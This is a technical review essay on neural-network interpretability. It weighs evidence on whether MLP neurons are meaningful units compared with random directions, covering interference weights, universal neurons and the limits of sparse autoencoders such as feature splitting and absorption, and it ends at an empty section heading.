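When features share a space, the network can have unwanted connections between them. In the pentagon, each input feature would ideally connect only to its own output, making $W^\top W$ the identity matrix. Instead, there are 20 unwanted connections, with strengths of 0.309 or −0.809. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call these interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. They trained two toy networks from different random seeds, each with 100 features in 20 dimensions. The useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other.

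Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found the same problem in a trained transformer. Their model has one layer, a residual stream with 256 coordinates, 1,024 ReLU neurons and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. The embedding and unembedding matrices directly connect every pair of tokens, and the strength of each connection is the dot product of two 256-dimensional vectors. There are about 16.8 million connections, but the two matrices contain only 2.1 million numbers, so training cannot set each connection separately.

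The model correctly completes "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN". The direct connection from "IN" scores "utions" highest, although that token never follows "IN" in the training data. The attention heads score "ely" highest, and the MLP layer scores "ATION" highest. The model predicts "E" because it is the only continuation that all three score fairly highly.

To separate useful connections from interference, Turner and colleagues measured two things:

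- Effectiveness is how much a connection changes the model's predictions. They estimate it as half the average variance of the connection's contributions to the token scores, weighting each token by its predicted probability. A large push toward a token that the model considers very unlikely therefore counts for little.
- Helpfulness is how much the loss rises when they remove the connection. If the loss falls instead, the connection was harmful.

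The connection from "IN" to "utions" was harmful, but about a thousand times less effective than the most effective connections from "IN". This was typical of the model. Its most effective connections were overwhelmingly helpful, and the best of them were at least ten times as effective as any harmful one.

To describe the whole model, Turner and colleagues replaced the MLP layer with 4,096 learned features and wrote out all of the roughly 331 million connections among tokens, positions, features and outputs. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats. But in a random sample of 7,765 connections, nearly half had a positive average effect, so removing the interference would still leave tens of millions of weights to explain. They suspect that a different set of units would give a simpler description.

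The direct connections between tokens are especially good evidence because nobody disputes what the units at either end are. They show that a trained model tolerates interference in its residual stream, though the model was very small and its loss was still falling when training stopped. This evidence doesn't settle whether neurons themselves are in superposition.

Crowding in the stream could make neurons look mixed even without superposition among the neurons. Suppose a neuron reads exactly one feature direction from a 256-dimensional stream. A random unrelated direction typically overlaps with it by about 1/16, and the largest overlap among 4,096 random directions would be a little over 0.2. The neuron would then respond to some unrelated features about a fifth as strongly as to its own, unless its threshold or its other weights suppressed those responses. Whether a researcher calls the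 neuron polysemantic might depend on how many of its weaker activations they examine.

### Compression in the stream but not in the neurons?

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes this division further and proposes that transformers compress features in the residual stream but not in their MLP neurons. The claim applies to well-trained models at or near full capacity, since a model with spare capacity doesn't need to compress features. Linsefors gives four reasons for the proposal.

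Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. In the invented layer with four neurons and six features, a threshold separated cat faces from everything else, but an MLP layer's second matrix is linear and can't apply one. If the matrix writes each feature as the average of its two neurons, an input with only a cat face adds cat faces to the stream at full strength and four absent features at half strength. With one neuron per feature, the ReLU would have set the absent features to zero before the layer wrote anything.

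Wider layers do better, however. If each feature uses 30 out of 1,000 neurons chosen at random, two features share about one neuron, and the false signal falls to about 3% of a true one. With ten features active, the false signals for an absent feature add up to about 30% of a true signal on average, but with a hundred active they add up to about three times a true signal. A constant offset can cancel the average but not the variation around it, which would be about a third of a true signal. The strength of Linsefors's argument therefore depends on how many features are active in a layer at once.

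A model has more need to pack features together in the residual stream than in a single MLP layer. GPT-3's residual stream has 12,288 coordinates, but the roughly 4.7 million neurons in its 96 MLP layers all write to it, and at most 12,288 of their output vectors can be mutually perpendicular. A single MLP layer has four times as many neurons as the stream has coordinates. Even so, a layer with more useful features than neurons could reduce its error by packing them into shared neurons, if the features were sparse enough.

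**Error correction takes too many neurons.** A network could use some of its neurons to clean up the noise, but Linsefors thinks this is probably not worthwhile. It isn't in the small example, because cleaning up six features takes six thresholds and therefore six neurons, which is enough to give each feature its own neuron in the first place. The trade-off changes if the next layer was going to use those features anyway, because its neurons can apply the thresholds as part of that computation. Linsefors's conclusion is plausible, but it is a judgment about this trade-off rather than a proof.

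Linsefors also cites results from VPD, a method that breaks a model's weight matrices into simple pieces. In the MLP layers, VPD identified fewer active pieces than there were neurons. We would expect more pieces than neurons if the layers performed many more separate computations than they had neurons. But VPD is designed to favor explanations that use few pieces on each input, so it might have merged or missed some.

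Toy models also leave the question open. Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks can compute absolute values of features in superposition. A later toy model appeared to compute 100 ReLU functions with only 50 neurons, but *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traces its advantage to noise in the residual stream. The noise mixed the inputs together, which in effect added a mixture of the inputs to the target outputs, and the model improved its score by reproducing that mixture. Removing the mixture eliminated the advantage.

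### More facts than neurons

One objection to Linsefors's view is that language models seem to know more facts than they have neurons. *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes this precise with a formula for building an MLP, without any training, that stores $F$ facts in a number of weights proportional to $F \log F$. No method can improve on that by more than a constant factor, since $F \log F$ is roughly the amount of information in an arbitrary list of $F$ answers. A layer with 1,280 stream coordinates and 5,120 neurons has about 13 million weights. If the constant factor were 1, with logarithms in base 2, the layer could hold about 680,000 facts, or more than 100 per neuron.

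However, a neuron can help store many facts and still have one clear meaning. Suppose a layer has 200 neurons for countries and 10 for relations, such as "capital of" and "currency of". The France neuron adds one point to every answer about France, and the capital neuron adds one point to every capital city. When the question is about the capital of France, both neurons are active, so Paris gets two points and every other answer gets at most one. The layer can therefore store 2,000 facts with 210 neurons that each represent a single country or relation.

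This arrangement works because the facts form a grid. A list of arbitrary pairings, such as names and telephone numbers, has no such pattern, so a layer that stored it near the theoretical limit would have to reuse each neuron for many unrelated entries. How many unrelated things a neuron responds to may therefore depend on how much of the model's knowledge follows a pattern. Shone and Dunlap's evidence suggests that this knowledge tends to follow one. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

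## Do neurons do better than random directions when tested?

A plausible description of a neuron is weak evidence that the neuron is a natural unit until we know how often the same method produces plausible descriptions of directions that aren't neurons.

The most direct comparison is between a layer's neurons and a random rotation of the same layer. Let $a$ be the list of neuron activations on some input, and let $Q$ be a random rotation. Each entry of $Qa$ is a weighted sum of all the neuron activations, and $Qa$ contains the same information as $a$ because the rotation can be undone. If the rotated entries score as well as the neurons on some test, then even high scores are no reason to think neurons are special.

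Untrained networks are another useful comparison. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that several interpretability methods give convincing explanations of networks whose weights are still random. They compare this to a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had searched many places without correcting for chance matches. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports the same problem for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), whose features got similar scores in trained and untrained models. Rotating a trained layer tests whether the neurons' axes are special, and repeating the test on an untrained network helps to show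 whether training made them so.

### Early comparisons

Christian Szegedy and colleagues compared neurons with random directions by eye in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They collected the images that most strongly activated a neuron in an image classifier, then the images that scored highest along a random combination of neurons. The images in each set seemed to share a theme. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* summarizes the result as a finding that individual neurons did not seem more interpretable than random combinations.

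Looking only at the top images may make random directions seem more interpretable than they are, though. Suppose a layer has 100 neurons, each silent on most images. In a random direction, a typical neuron has a weight of about 0.1, and one of them is likely to have a weight near 0.25. If an image drives that neuron to 20, the neuron alone adds 5 to the image's score along the direction. An ordinary image that activates ten neurons to a level of 2 typically scores about 0.6, positive or negative. The top images for the random direction would then mostly be top images for a single neuron, and viewers would see that neuron's theme.

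In *Network Dissection* (2017), David Bau, Bolei Zhou and colleagues found a large difference between neurons and random directions, using a fixed scoring rule instead of judgment by eye. They used images in which people had outlined and labeled objects, parts, materials and other concepts. For each neuron, they marked the places where its activation was in its top 0.5% and compared these with the outlines of each concept. The score was the area of overlap divided by the total area covered by the two together. If a neuron's best score was above 0.04, it counted as a detector for that concept. When they applied a random rotation to the 256 channels of one layer in a scene classifier, the number of different concepts with a detector fell by about 80%. Smaller rotations removed fewer detectors.

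This is good evidence that the neurons' axes mattered in that network, because the rotated layer contained the same information and was tested by the same rule. However, people chose the list of concepts, so a rotated direction could have responded to something real that was not on the list.

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, had neurons from a small one-layer language model rated for interpretability on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. Learned features from the same layer scored far higher.

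In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023), Steven Bills and colleagues automated the interpretation of neurons. GPT-4 wrote a description of a GPT-2 neuron from text that activated it. Using only that description, it then predicted the neuron's activation on each token of other text, and the score measured how well the predictions matched the real activations. Cammarata, who started the project, says only about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable by the project's most generous measure.

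Even when neurons are hard to describe, they can still score higher than random directions. In one layer of a small GPT-2 model, Bills and colleagues found that descriptions scored about 0.15 on average for neurons and 0.06 for random directions. Directions they adjusted to raise the score reached about 0.72.

*autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* also compared learned features with both neurons and random directions. An SAE feature usually subtracts a constant from its activation and then applies a ReLU. This removes weak activations, which tend to be noisy, so it could give the learned features an unfair advantage. They kept a clear advantage even when tested without the subtraction. The same issue affects any study that examines only a neuron's strongest activations, because random directions might also look cleaner if we discarded their weak activations.

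### How many units does a task need?

Descriptions are not the only way to compare neurons with other units. Arora and colleagues measured how many units of each kind a model needs for a task. In their main test, Llama 3.1 8B has to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The secretaries near the cars have", where "has" would be wrong. They proceeded as follows:

1. They took 300 pairs of sentence openings that differ in whether the subject is singular or plural, and estimated how much each unit at each position contributes to the model's preference for the right verb.
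2. They kept the units with the largest contributions and fixed all other units of the same kind at their average activations.
3. On 40 new pairs, they measured how much of the preference remained.

The result is a number called faithfulness,

$$\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the preference for the right verb in the full model ($M$), with only the chosen units working normally ($C$), or with every unit at its average ($\varnothing$). If these preferences are 5, 4.6 and 1, faithfulness is 3.6/4, or 0.9. Arora and colleagues also did the reverse and fixed only the chosen units at their averages. If those units do all the work, this should remove the preference entirely.

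Earlier studies had usually represented an MLP layer by its output, after the second matrix, rather than by its neurons. Arora and colleagues found that circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output coordinates. SAE features still did somewhat better than neurons when contributions were estimated the usual way, by averaging gradients over many steps. The gap closed when they switched to RelP, which replaces each nonlinearity with a linear approximation for the given input. About 200 neurons then gave nearly perfect results in both directions. Neurons also remained competitive with SAE features in two Gemma 2 models.

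The choice of axes can change the size of a circuit even when the layer's total contribution stays the same. To a first approximation, a unit contributes the change in its activation times the effect that each unit of activation has on the answer. Suppose that, in a layer of four neurons, only the first changes, by 4, and its effect is 1:

| | Change in activation | Effect per unit | Contributions |
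|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | (4, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (4, 0, 0, 0) |
| Rotated axes | (2, 2, 2, 2) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | (1, 1, 1, 1) |

The contributions add up to 4 in both rows. One neuron accounts for the whole total, but we would need all four rotated units to account for it.

The hundredfold difference between neurons and output coordinates fits this picture, since the layer's output is the neurons' combined contribution expressed in the residual stream's coordinates. But the difference may not be due to the axes alone. The output has fewer coordinates than there are neurons, and its coordinates' largest contributions came mostly from the model's last two layers, while those of neurons were spread more evenly through the model. Rotating the neuron activations themselves would isolate the effect of the axes.

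Comparing neurons with SAE features is a harder test than comparing them with a random rotation, because SAEs are trained to find directions that give a sparse description. Neurons do about as well on this task, which is strong evidence that they are not a bad basis for tracing computations. Using neurons also avoids a weakness of SAEs, which reproduce a layer's activations only approximately. Arora and colleagues counted the leftover error as one of the units in the SAE circuit.

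They then traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method picked out 257 neurons. They chose 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted these into six groups, including "Texas", "capital" and "say Austin". For five of the six groups, changing the group's strength changed the model's top answer. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name capitals of other states. In most of 50 such questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron changed the top answer from the capital to the state.

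These interventions show that some neurons have effects that match their descriptions, but not that neurons do this better than other directions. People also selected the 23 neurons partly because their descriptions made sense.

### Keeping only the strongest activations

Tigges and colleagues studied how much Qwen3.6-35B-A3B depends on its weakly active neurons. In this mixture-of-experts model, each MLP layer consists of many small MLPs called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. The chosen experts have 4,096 neurons per layer in total. For each token, Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 neurons with the strongest activations in each layer and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

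We can estimate how a randomly rotated layer would do. Each rotated unit is a sum over many neurons, so its values would be roughly Gaussian and not concentrated in a few coordinates. The table shows the share of the activation vector's squared length in the strongest 7.8% of its coordinates. For the neurons, we assume an untrained network with random weights, so that the weighted sums entering the nonlinearity are independent Gaussian draws.

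| Coordinates | Squared length in the strongest 7.8% |
|---|---|
| Randomly rotated axes (Gaussian values) | 38% |
| Untrained ReLU neurons | 57% |
| Untrained gated neurons, the kind Qwen3.6 uses | 79% |

Squared length is only a rough guide to the effect on loss, but discarding 62% of it would probably do far more damage than discarding 21%. Neurons should therefore beat random directions on this test. They should also beat them in an untrained network, because a gated neuron multiplies two numbers and the product is usually small but occasionally large. This sparsity follows largely from the architecture, so the 2.9% figure is weak evidence by itself about whether neurons have meanings. It does show that we can leave most activations out of an explanation without losing much, which is useful for explaining a model neuron by neuron.

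The reply by inneratom-ai tested whether this holds in other models. It covers 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters, 17 of them dense (without separate experts). For each model, inneratom-ai looked for the smallest share of neurons that keeps the rise in loss within 2.9%. In Gemma 3, this share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needs for each token still rises steeply. The other dense families show the same pattern to different degrees:

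| Model family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Even the smallest of these numbers is far larger than the 200 neurons in the verb circuits. But a verb circuit only has to preserve the preference for one verb over another, with the remaining neurons held at their average activations. In the tests by Tigges and colleagues and inneratom-ai, the remaining neurons are set to zero, and the model still has to predict ordinary text almost as well as before. A few neurons can therefore be enough to explain one choice, even if explaining everything the model does on a token takes far more.

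The reply also counts the neurons in Qwen3.6 again. Tigges and colleagues had left one expert untouched, a shared expert that runs on every token. Including its neurons raises the share of active neurons kept from 7.8% to about 18%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, including those in the shared expert, the model needed 12% of them to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. At 12%, the model is less sparse than at the original 7.8%, but still sparser than any of the Gemma 3 models.

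Neurons' apparent selectivity may also come partly from the router. In mixture-of-experts models, a neuron's strongest activations tend to fall on only a few different tokens, at least among those the router sends to its expert. When inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, the neurons in two models looked almost as selective. A neuron can therefore seem specialized simply because it receives a narrow selection of text. This may matter less for Qwen3.6, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token is being routed, but inneratom-ai has not yet run the test on that model.

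### How many jobs does a neuron have?

The neurons that remain in a sparse set aren't necessarily understandable. Cammarata's figure of about 90% for neurons with one main job comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. Cammarata counts each sign of a neuron's activation, or "pole," separately. About 7% of poles have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are still unexplained.

Cammarata acknowledges that these percentages depend on several choices, such as whether closely related idioms in two languages count as one thing and how weak an activation to include. A neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic responds more weakly to voyages in general and to steam engines, so including weak activations adds topics, though usually related ones. The tools also make mistakes. The Titanic neuron seemed to respond to unrelated things until Cammarata noticed that it often fires when the next word is "boat".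 The tool had missed this because it only analyzed earlier text.

The increase from 1.7% in 2023 to 90% in 2026 is hard to interpret because the models, the tools and the standard for success all changed. If the same tools showed that 90% of random directions in Qwen3-32B also seemed to have one main job, the increase would be due to better tools or a more generous standard, not to anything special about neurons. Until someone reports that comparison, the 90% figure is evidence that we can describe neurons, but not that they are better units than other directions. inneratom-ai has announced a study in which people or models will label neurons to check the figure.

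Tigges and colleagues rely less on judgment by examining how a neuron works as well as what activates it. For each neuron, they trace which earlier neurons drive it and how later ones use its output, then group activations that involve similar connections into "modes". Most neurons have either a single mode or one mode with far more effect than the rest. They also include random-direction baselines in this analysis.

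They then had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them, which they tested in several ways:

- A judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A model used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. Substituting the simulated activations for the real ones recovered 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, as a share of the most that they could have recovered.
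- Agents used the description to write new text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is fairly easy, since random text will rarely be about whatever activates a given neuron. The other two are harder to pass with a vague description. But we can't tell from a high score for neurons how a rotated direction would score, and rotated directions could well be somewhat predictable.

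The choice of text can also affect the result. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that an explanation is most valuable if it predicts what a model will do in unfamiliar situations, so tests should include gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. The post gives no results, but earlier work supports the concern. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues found that a unit in the language model BERT could seem to encode one simple concept in one collection of text and a different concept in another. The same happened with combinations of units. Tigges and colleagues partly address this problem by using new text written by agents, but the agents wrote it to fit the description, so it can't reveal an unrelated use of the neuron that nobody thought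 to look for.

### What neurons add to the stream

Shone and Dunlap focus on what a neuron writes to the residual stream, which they read with the J-lens. One neuron adds "John" for both the password cracker and the Gospel writer, but its automatic description, based only on what activates it, did not mention the name. They also tested their readings by switching neurons off. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

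This figure and Cammarata's 90% measure different things. Cammarata estimates what share of neuron poles have one main function across all the text they respond to, while Shone and Dunlap count individual occasions. A neuron that contributes one concept in one context and an unrelated concept in another would count against Cammarata's figure but not Shone and Dunlap's. Neurons rarely contribute two concepts on the same occasion, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to explain a particular output, but this doesn't show how random directions would do on the same measure.

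Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs from one layer to another and found that they kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Researchers had doubted whether neurons in different layers could be compared. But the result is probably better evidence about the residual stream, which all the layers share, than about neurons. If "John" has the same direction at layers 10 and 20, a combination of two neurons' output vectors should keep its meaning just as well as either one alone.

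The second part of Shone and Dunlap's study compares neurons with directions that researchers had trained for a purpose. Neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples, though they did better than searches for keywords or similar text. When added to the stream to change a model's behavior, neurons' output vectors worked about as well as trained methods. The comparison is fairly demanding, since the neurons needed no extra training. But a language model or a similarity search chose suitable neurons from a very large number of candidates. Measuring how much of the success is due to the neurons' axes would require searching an equally large set of random directions in the same way.

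### Do separately trained networks share neurons?

We can also compare neurons with random directions without describing either. We can train two networks on similar data from different random starting weights, then check whether individual neurons in one match neurons in the other. Any match that depends on the original axes should get worse when we rotate one network.

Suppose two independent features, $f_1$ and $f_2$, have equal variance. Networks A and B each have one neuron per feature, but in opposite orders. Each neuron in A then has a correlation of 1 with a neuron in B. If we rotate B's neurons by 45 degrees, they become $(f_1+f_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(f_2-f_1)/\sqrt{2}$, and the best correlation drops to about 0.71. A method that allows any rotation would find a perfect match both before and after this change. If the networks had agreed only up to a random rotation, rotating B again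 would not have changed the best correlation on average.

Wes Gurnee and colleagues applied this idea to language models in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024). They took five GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds and measured the correlation between every pair of neurons in different models over 100 million tokens. With tens of thousands of candidates, even an arbitrary direction will match some neuron fairly well, so they also computed the best matches after randomly mixing the other models' neurons and subtracted these baseline correlations from the real ones. A neuron counted as universal if the difference was above 0.5 on average. Between 1% and 5% of neurons passed, and most of those had clear interpretations.

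A small group of neurons therefore match across models much better than rotated directions do. The result is less clear for the other 95% or more. A neuron whose best match had a correlation of 0.6, against a baseline of 0.2, would have failed the test despite clearly beating the baseline. A neuron would also fail if another model split its function between two neurons. But some of the failures may reflect real differences between the models, such as the accidental sharing of neurons that Lecomte and colleagues describe.

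Image models seem to share more, as when Godfrey and colleagues joined parts of two classifiers by matching their neurons. Meenakshi Khosla and colleagues tested for shared axes more broadly in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (2024), using measures that detect rotations but not changes in the order of the neurons. Trained vision and hearing networks consistently favored certain axes, as did human brains, and the networks' axes partly aligned with the brains'. The brain data include fMRI recordings, in which each measurement combines the activity of many cells, so the shared axes need not be those of single cells.

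The tests across networks are some of the best evidence that neurons differ from random directions in trained networks. Axes that different networks share can't be an arbitrary choice by whoever wrote down the network, and the tests didn't need a judge to decide whether a unit made sense. They don't show what the axes mean, since two networks could develop the same mixed neuron if the same mixture were useful to both.

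In *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning* (2025), Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla compared dozens of vision models, both by matching neurons one to one and by allowing a rotation. One-to-one matching worked significantly better than chance, but allowing a rotation worked better still, and nearly as well as allowing any linear map. Separately trained networks therefore share some structure that one-to-one matching misses, because it lies along directions that combine several neurons.

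## Do learned feature directions form a unique list of units?

If separately trained networks share directions that combine several neurons, perhaps those directions are the real units. The rotation argument doesn't rule out feature directions, because they are part of what the network represents and rotate with the axes, but it doesn't rule out random directions either. If feature directions are a network's parts, something must distinguish them from all other directions, and different searches should find the same list.

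This search is based on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent high-level concepts as directions in activation space. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) quotes Chris Olah's version, in which the network adds the directions of features that are present together and uses a longer vector for a feature that is more intense or more certain. Bricken and colleagues reason that if this is right, there may be a basic set of directions from which the network builds all the others.

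Bricken and colleagues first tried to give each feature its own neuron by training networks in which very few neurons could be active at once. The neurons still mixed unrelated features, even when only one could fire at a time. Suppose a model has a single on-off neuron and four equally common inputs, A to D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token correctly and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favors the mixed neuron. They then looked for feature directions in networks that had already finished training.

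### How a sparse autoencoder works

Their tool was the sparse autoencoder. It is a small network with one hidden layer, whose hidden units researchers call latents. There are usually many more latents than the activation vector has coordinates. For an activation vector $x$, the SAE does the following:

1. The encoder computes a value for each latent, $f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}})$. Most of the values should be zero.
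2. The decoder multiplies each latent's value by that latent's direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds up the results to get the reconstruction $\hat x = W_{\text{dec}}f + b_{\text{dec}}$.
3. Training adjusts all the weights to minimize

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, the second penalizes active latents, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Researchers usually fix the length of every decoder direction at 1, because otherwise the SAE could shrink the penalty by making the directions longer and the latents smaller. A popular variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest latents on each input.

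The method does not depend on the axes, because the encoder and decoder can rotate with them, but it can still have more than one good answer. Suppose the activation vector is (3, 4) and the available directions are "blue" along (1, 0), "square" along (0, 1) and "blue square" along (0.6, 0.8).

| Latents used | Reconstruction | Sparsity penalty with λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Blue at 3, square at 4 | (3, 4) | 0.7 |
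| Blue square at 5 | (3, 4) | 0.5 |

Both reconstructions are perfect, but the second has a lower loss because it is sparser. The loss has no term for whether later layers treat color and shape separately.

### When the answer is unique

Three directions in a plane always depend on one another, which is why (3, 4) had two descriptions. With more dimensions and few active features, there can be just one. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved this for data in which every vector is an exact sum of at most $k$ entries from an unknown dictionary of $m$ directions. They need two conditions:

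- Two different codes, each with at most $k$ active entries, never produce the same vector. This is the spark condition.
- The data include enough varied examples of every combination of $k$ entries.

Any other dictionary of $m$ directions that reproduces the data exactly, with at most $k$ active at a time, must then be the same except for the order and scale of its entries.

When $k = 1$, every vector is a multiple of one dictionary entry, so the data lie on $m$ lines through the origin, and a second dictionary of $m$ entries must have one entry on each line. When $k = 2$, vectors that combine entries 1 and 2 fill a plane, and vectors that combine entries 1 and 3 fill another. The two planes meet in the line through entry 1.

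Almost every dictionary satisfies the spark condition if the space has at least $2k$ dimensions, as Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) point out in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*. The data requirement is much harder to meet. One version of Hillar and Sommer's theorem uses $k+1$ random examples of each combination of $k$ directions. For an SAE with 16,384 latents and 64 active at a time, that comes to more than $10^{180}$ examples, while researchers typically train on about a billion. That many examples would guarantee uniqueness, but far fewer can be enough. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built synthetic activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the directions with far fewer than the $10^{50}$ examples that the theorem's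 guarantee would require.

Garfinkle and Hillar extend the result to noisy data and to learned dictionaries with more entries than the true one. If the noise is small enough, the error in the recovered directions is at most proportional to the noise. For an example of a dictionary that is too large, suppose 16 true entries are arranged in a 4-by-4 grid, and each vector combines the entries of one row or one column. Someone who looks for 18 entries is still guaranteed to find at least 14 of the true ones, given enough data.

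Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that TopK SAEs are well placed to meet such conditions. Training fixes the number of active latents and pushes the reconstruction error toward zero. It also encourages what Song and colleagues call a round trip, in which decoding a sparse code and encoding the result gives back the same code. An SAE that always did this would satisfy the spark condition, because if two different codes decoded to the same vector, the encoder could not return both.

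Language-model activations depart from the theorems' assumptions in several ways. A typical SAE for GPT-2 leaves about 11% of the variance unexplained, which is hard to treat as slight noise. Nobody knows the true number of features, or how many are active at once. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves a uniqueness result that covers an unknown number of features, but it identifies the smallest sufficient set, whereas an SAE's size is chosen before training. Real features may also point in similar directions, which allows several sparse combinations to fit the same activation. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), this similarity is probably unavoidable in language models. One remedy in that review is to fine-tune the language model together with the SAE while keeping the directions perpendicular. This makes the decomposition unique, but it then describes the altered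 model rather than the original.

How often a feature occurs also affects whether an SAE finds it. When Korznikov and colleagues made some of their synthetic features much rarer than others, the share of features that the TopK SAE recovered fell from 99.9% to 43%. Three other designs found only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all common, although every design explained about 71% of the variance. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right directions, even when right directions exist.

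### Finer and coarser lists

Researchers noticed early that the features an SAE learns depend on how many latents it has. Bricken and colleagues found one latent for text in base64 (a way of writing binary data as characters). A larger SAE replaced it with three, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII, an effect called feature splitting.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether any dictionary size gives a canonical list of units, meaning one that is unique, complete and atomic. They tested completeness by moving latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE missed. If it gets worse, the smaller SAE already had that information and now counts it twice. They found both kinds of latent. For example, a GPT-2 SAE with 1,536 latents had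 one for the phrase "make sure", and no latent in a 768-latent SAE was close to it. Larger dictionaries therefore capture some information that smaller ones miss, as well as dividing the same concepts more finely.

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested whether latents are atomic by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. The second SAE described each of the first's 49,152 latents as a combination of about four "meta-latents", drawn from a set of 2,304. The latent for Albert Einstein was split into meta-latents such as scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

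The meta-latents explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the parts listed for the Einstein latent don't fully account for it. Our ability to split a direction also doesn't show that the network splits it. Einstein's vector could overlap with the one for scientists because both lead to similar predictions. But the experiment gives reason to doubt that larger dictionaries approach a list of basic elements, since the sparsity penalty favors latents that combine elements. In an example from Leask and colleagues, an SAE can represent three colors and three shapes with six latents, one for each color and each shape, with two active on every input. A larger SAE can use nine latents, one for each combination, so that only one is active on each input.

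### Latents with gaps

Splitting may be harmless, because "starts with uppercase L" and "starts with lowercase L" are both good concepts. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, describe a worse case. One SAE for Gemma 2 2B has a latent that seems to detect words starting with S. It fires on most such words but not on "short", which has its own latent. The "short" latent has absorbed some of the "starts with S" direction, and when they removed that component, switching the latent off no longer had much effect on the model's ability to name the first letter.

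The sparsity penalty favors absorbing a general feature into the latent for a more specific one. Suppose the general feature points along (1, 0) and the specific one along (0, 1), both with strength 1. The general feature is present on 25% of inputs and the specific one on 5%, always together with the general one. An SAE with one latent for each feature has an average total activation of 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30. If the second latent instead points along (0.71, 0.71), and the first is inactive whenever the second fires, the total is 0.20 + 0.05 × 1.41, or about 0.27, and the reconstruction is still perfect. Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs on a similar toy problem and got the absorbed solution. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all of them.

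This example also breaks the theorem's second condition, since the specific feature never appears without the general one. Concepts often form such hierarchies (every dog is an animal), so the failure should be common. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the dictionary size or sparsity did not eliminate it. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) concludes from theory that SAEs can fully recover features that are extremely sparse and do not overlap. This would favor specific features over general ones, which is consistent with absorption. *Tree SAE* (2026) tries to build the hierarchy into the dictionary.

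### Does a second run find the same list?

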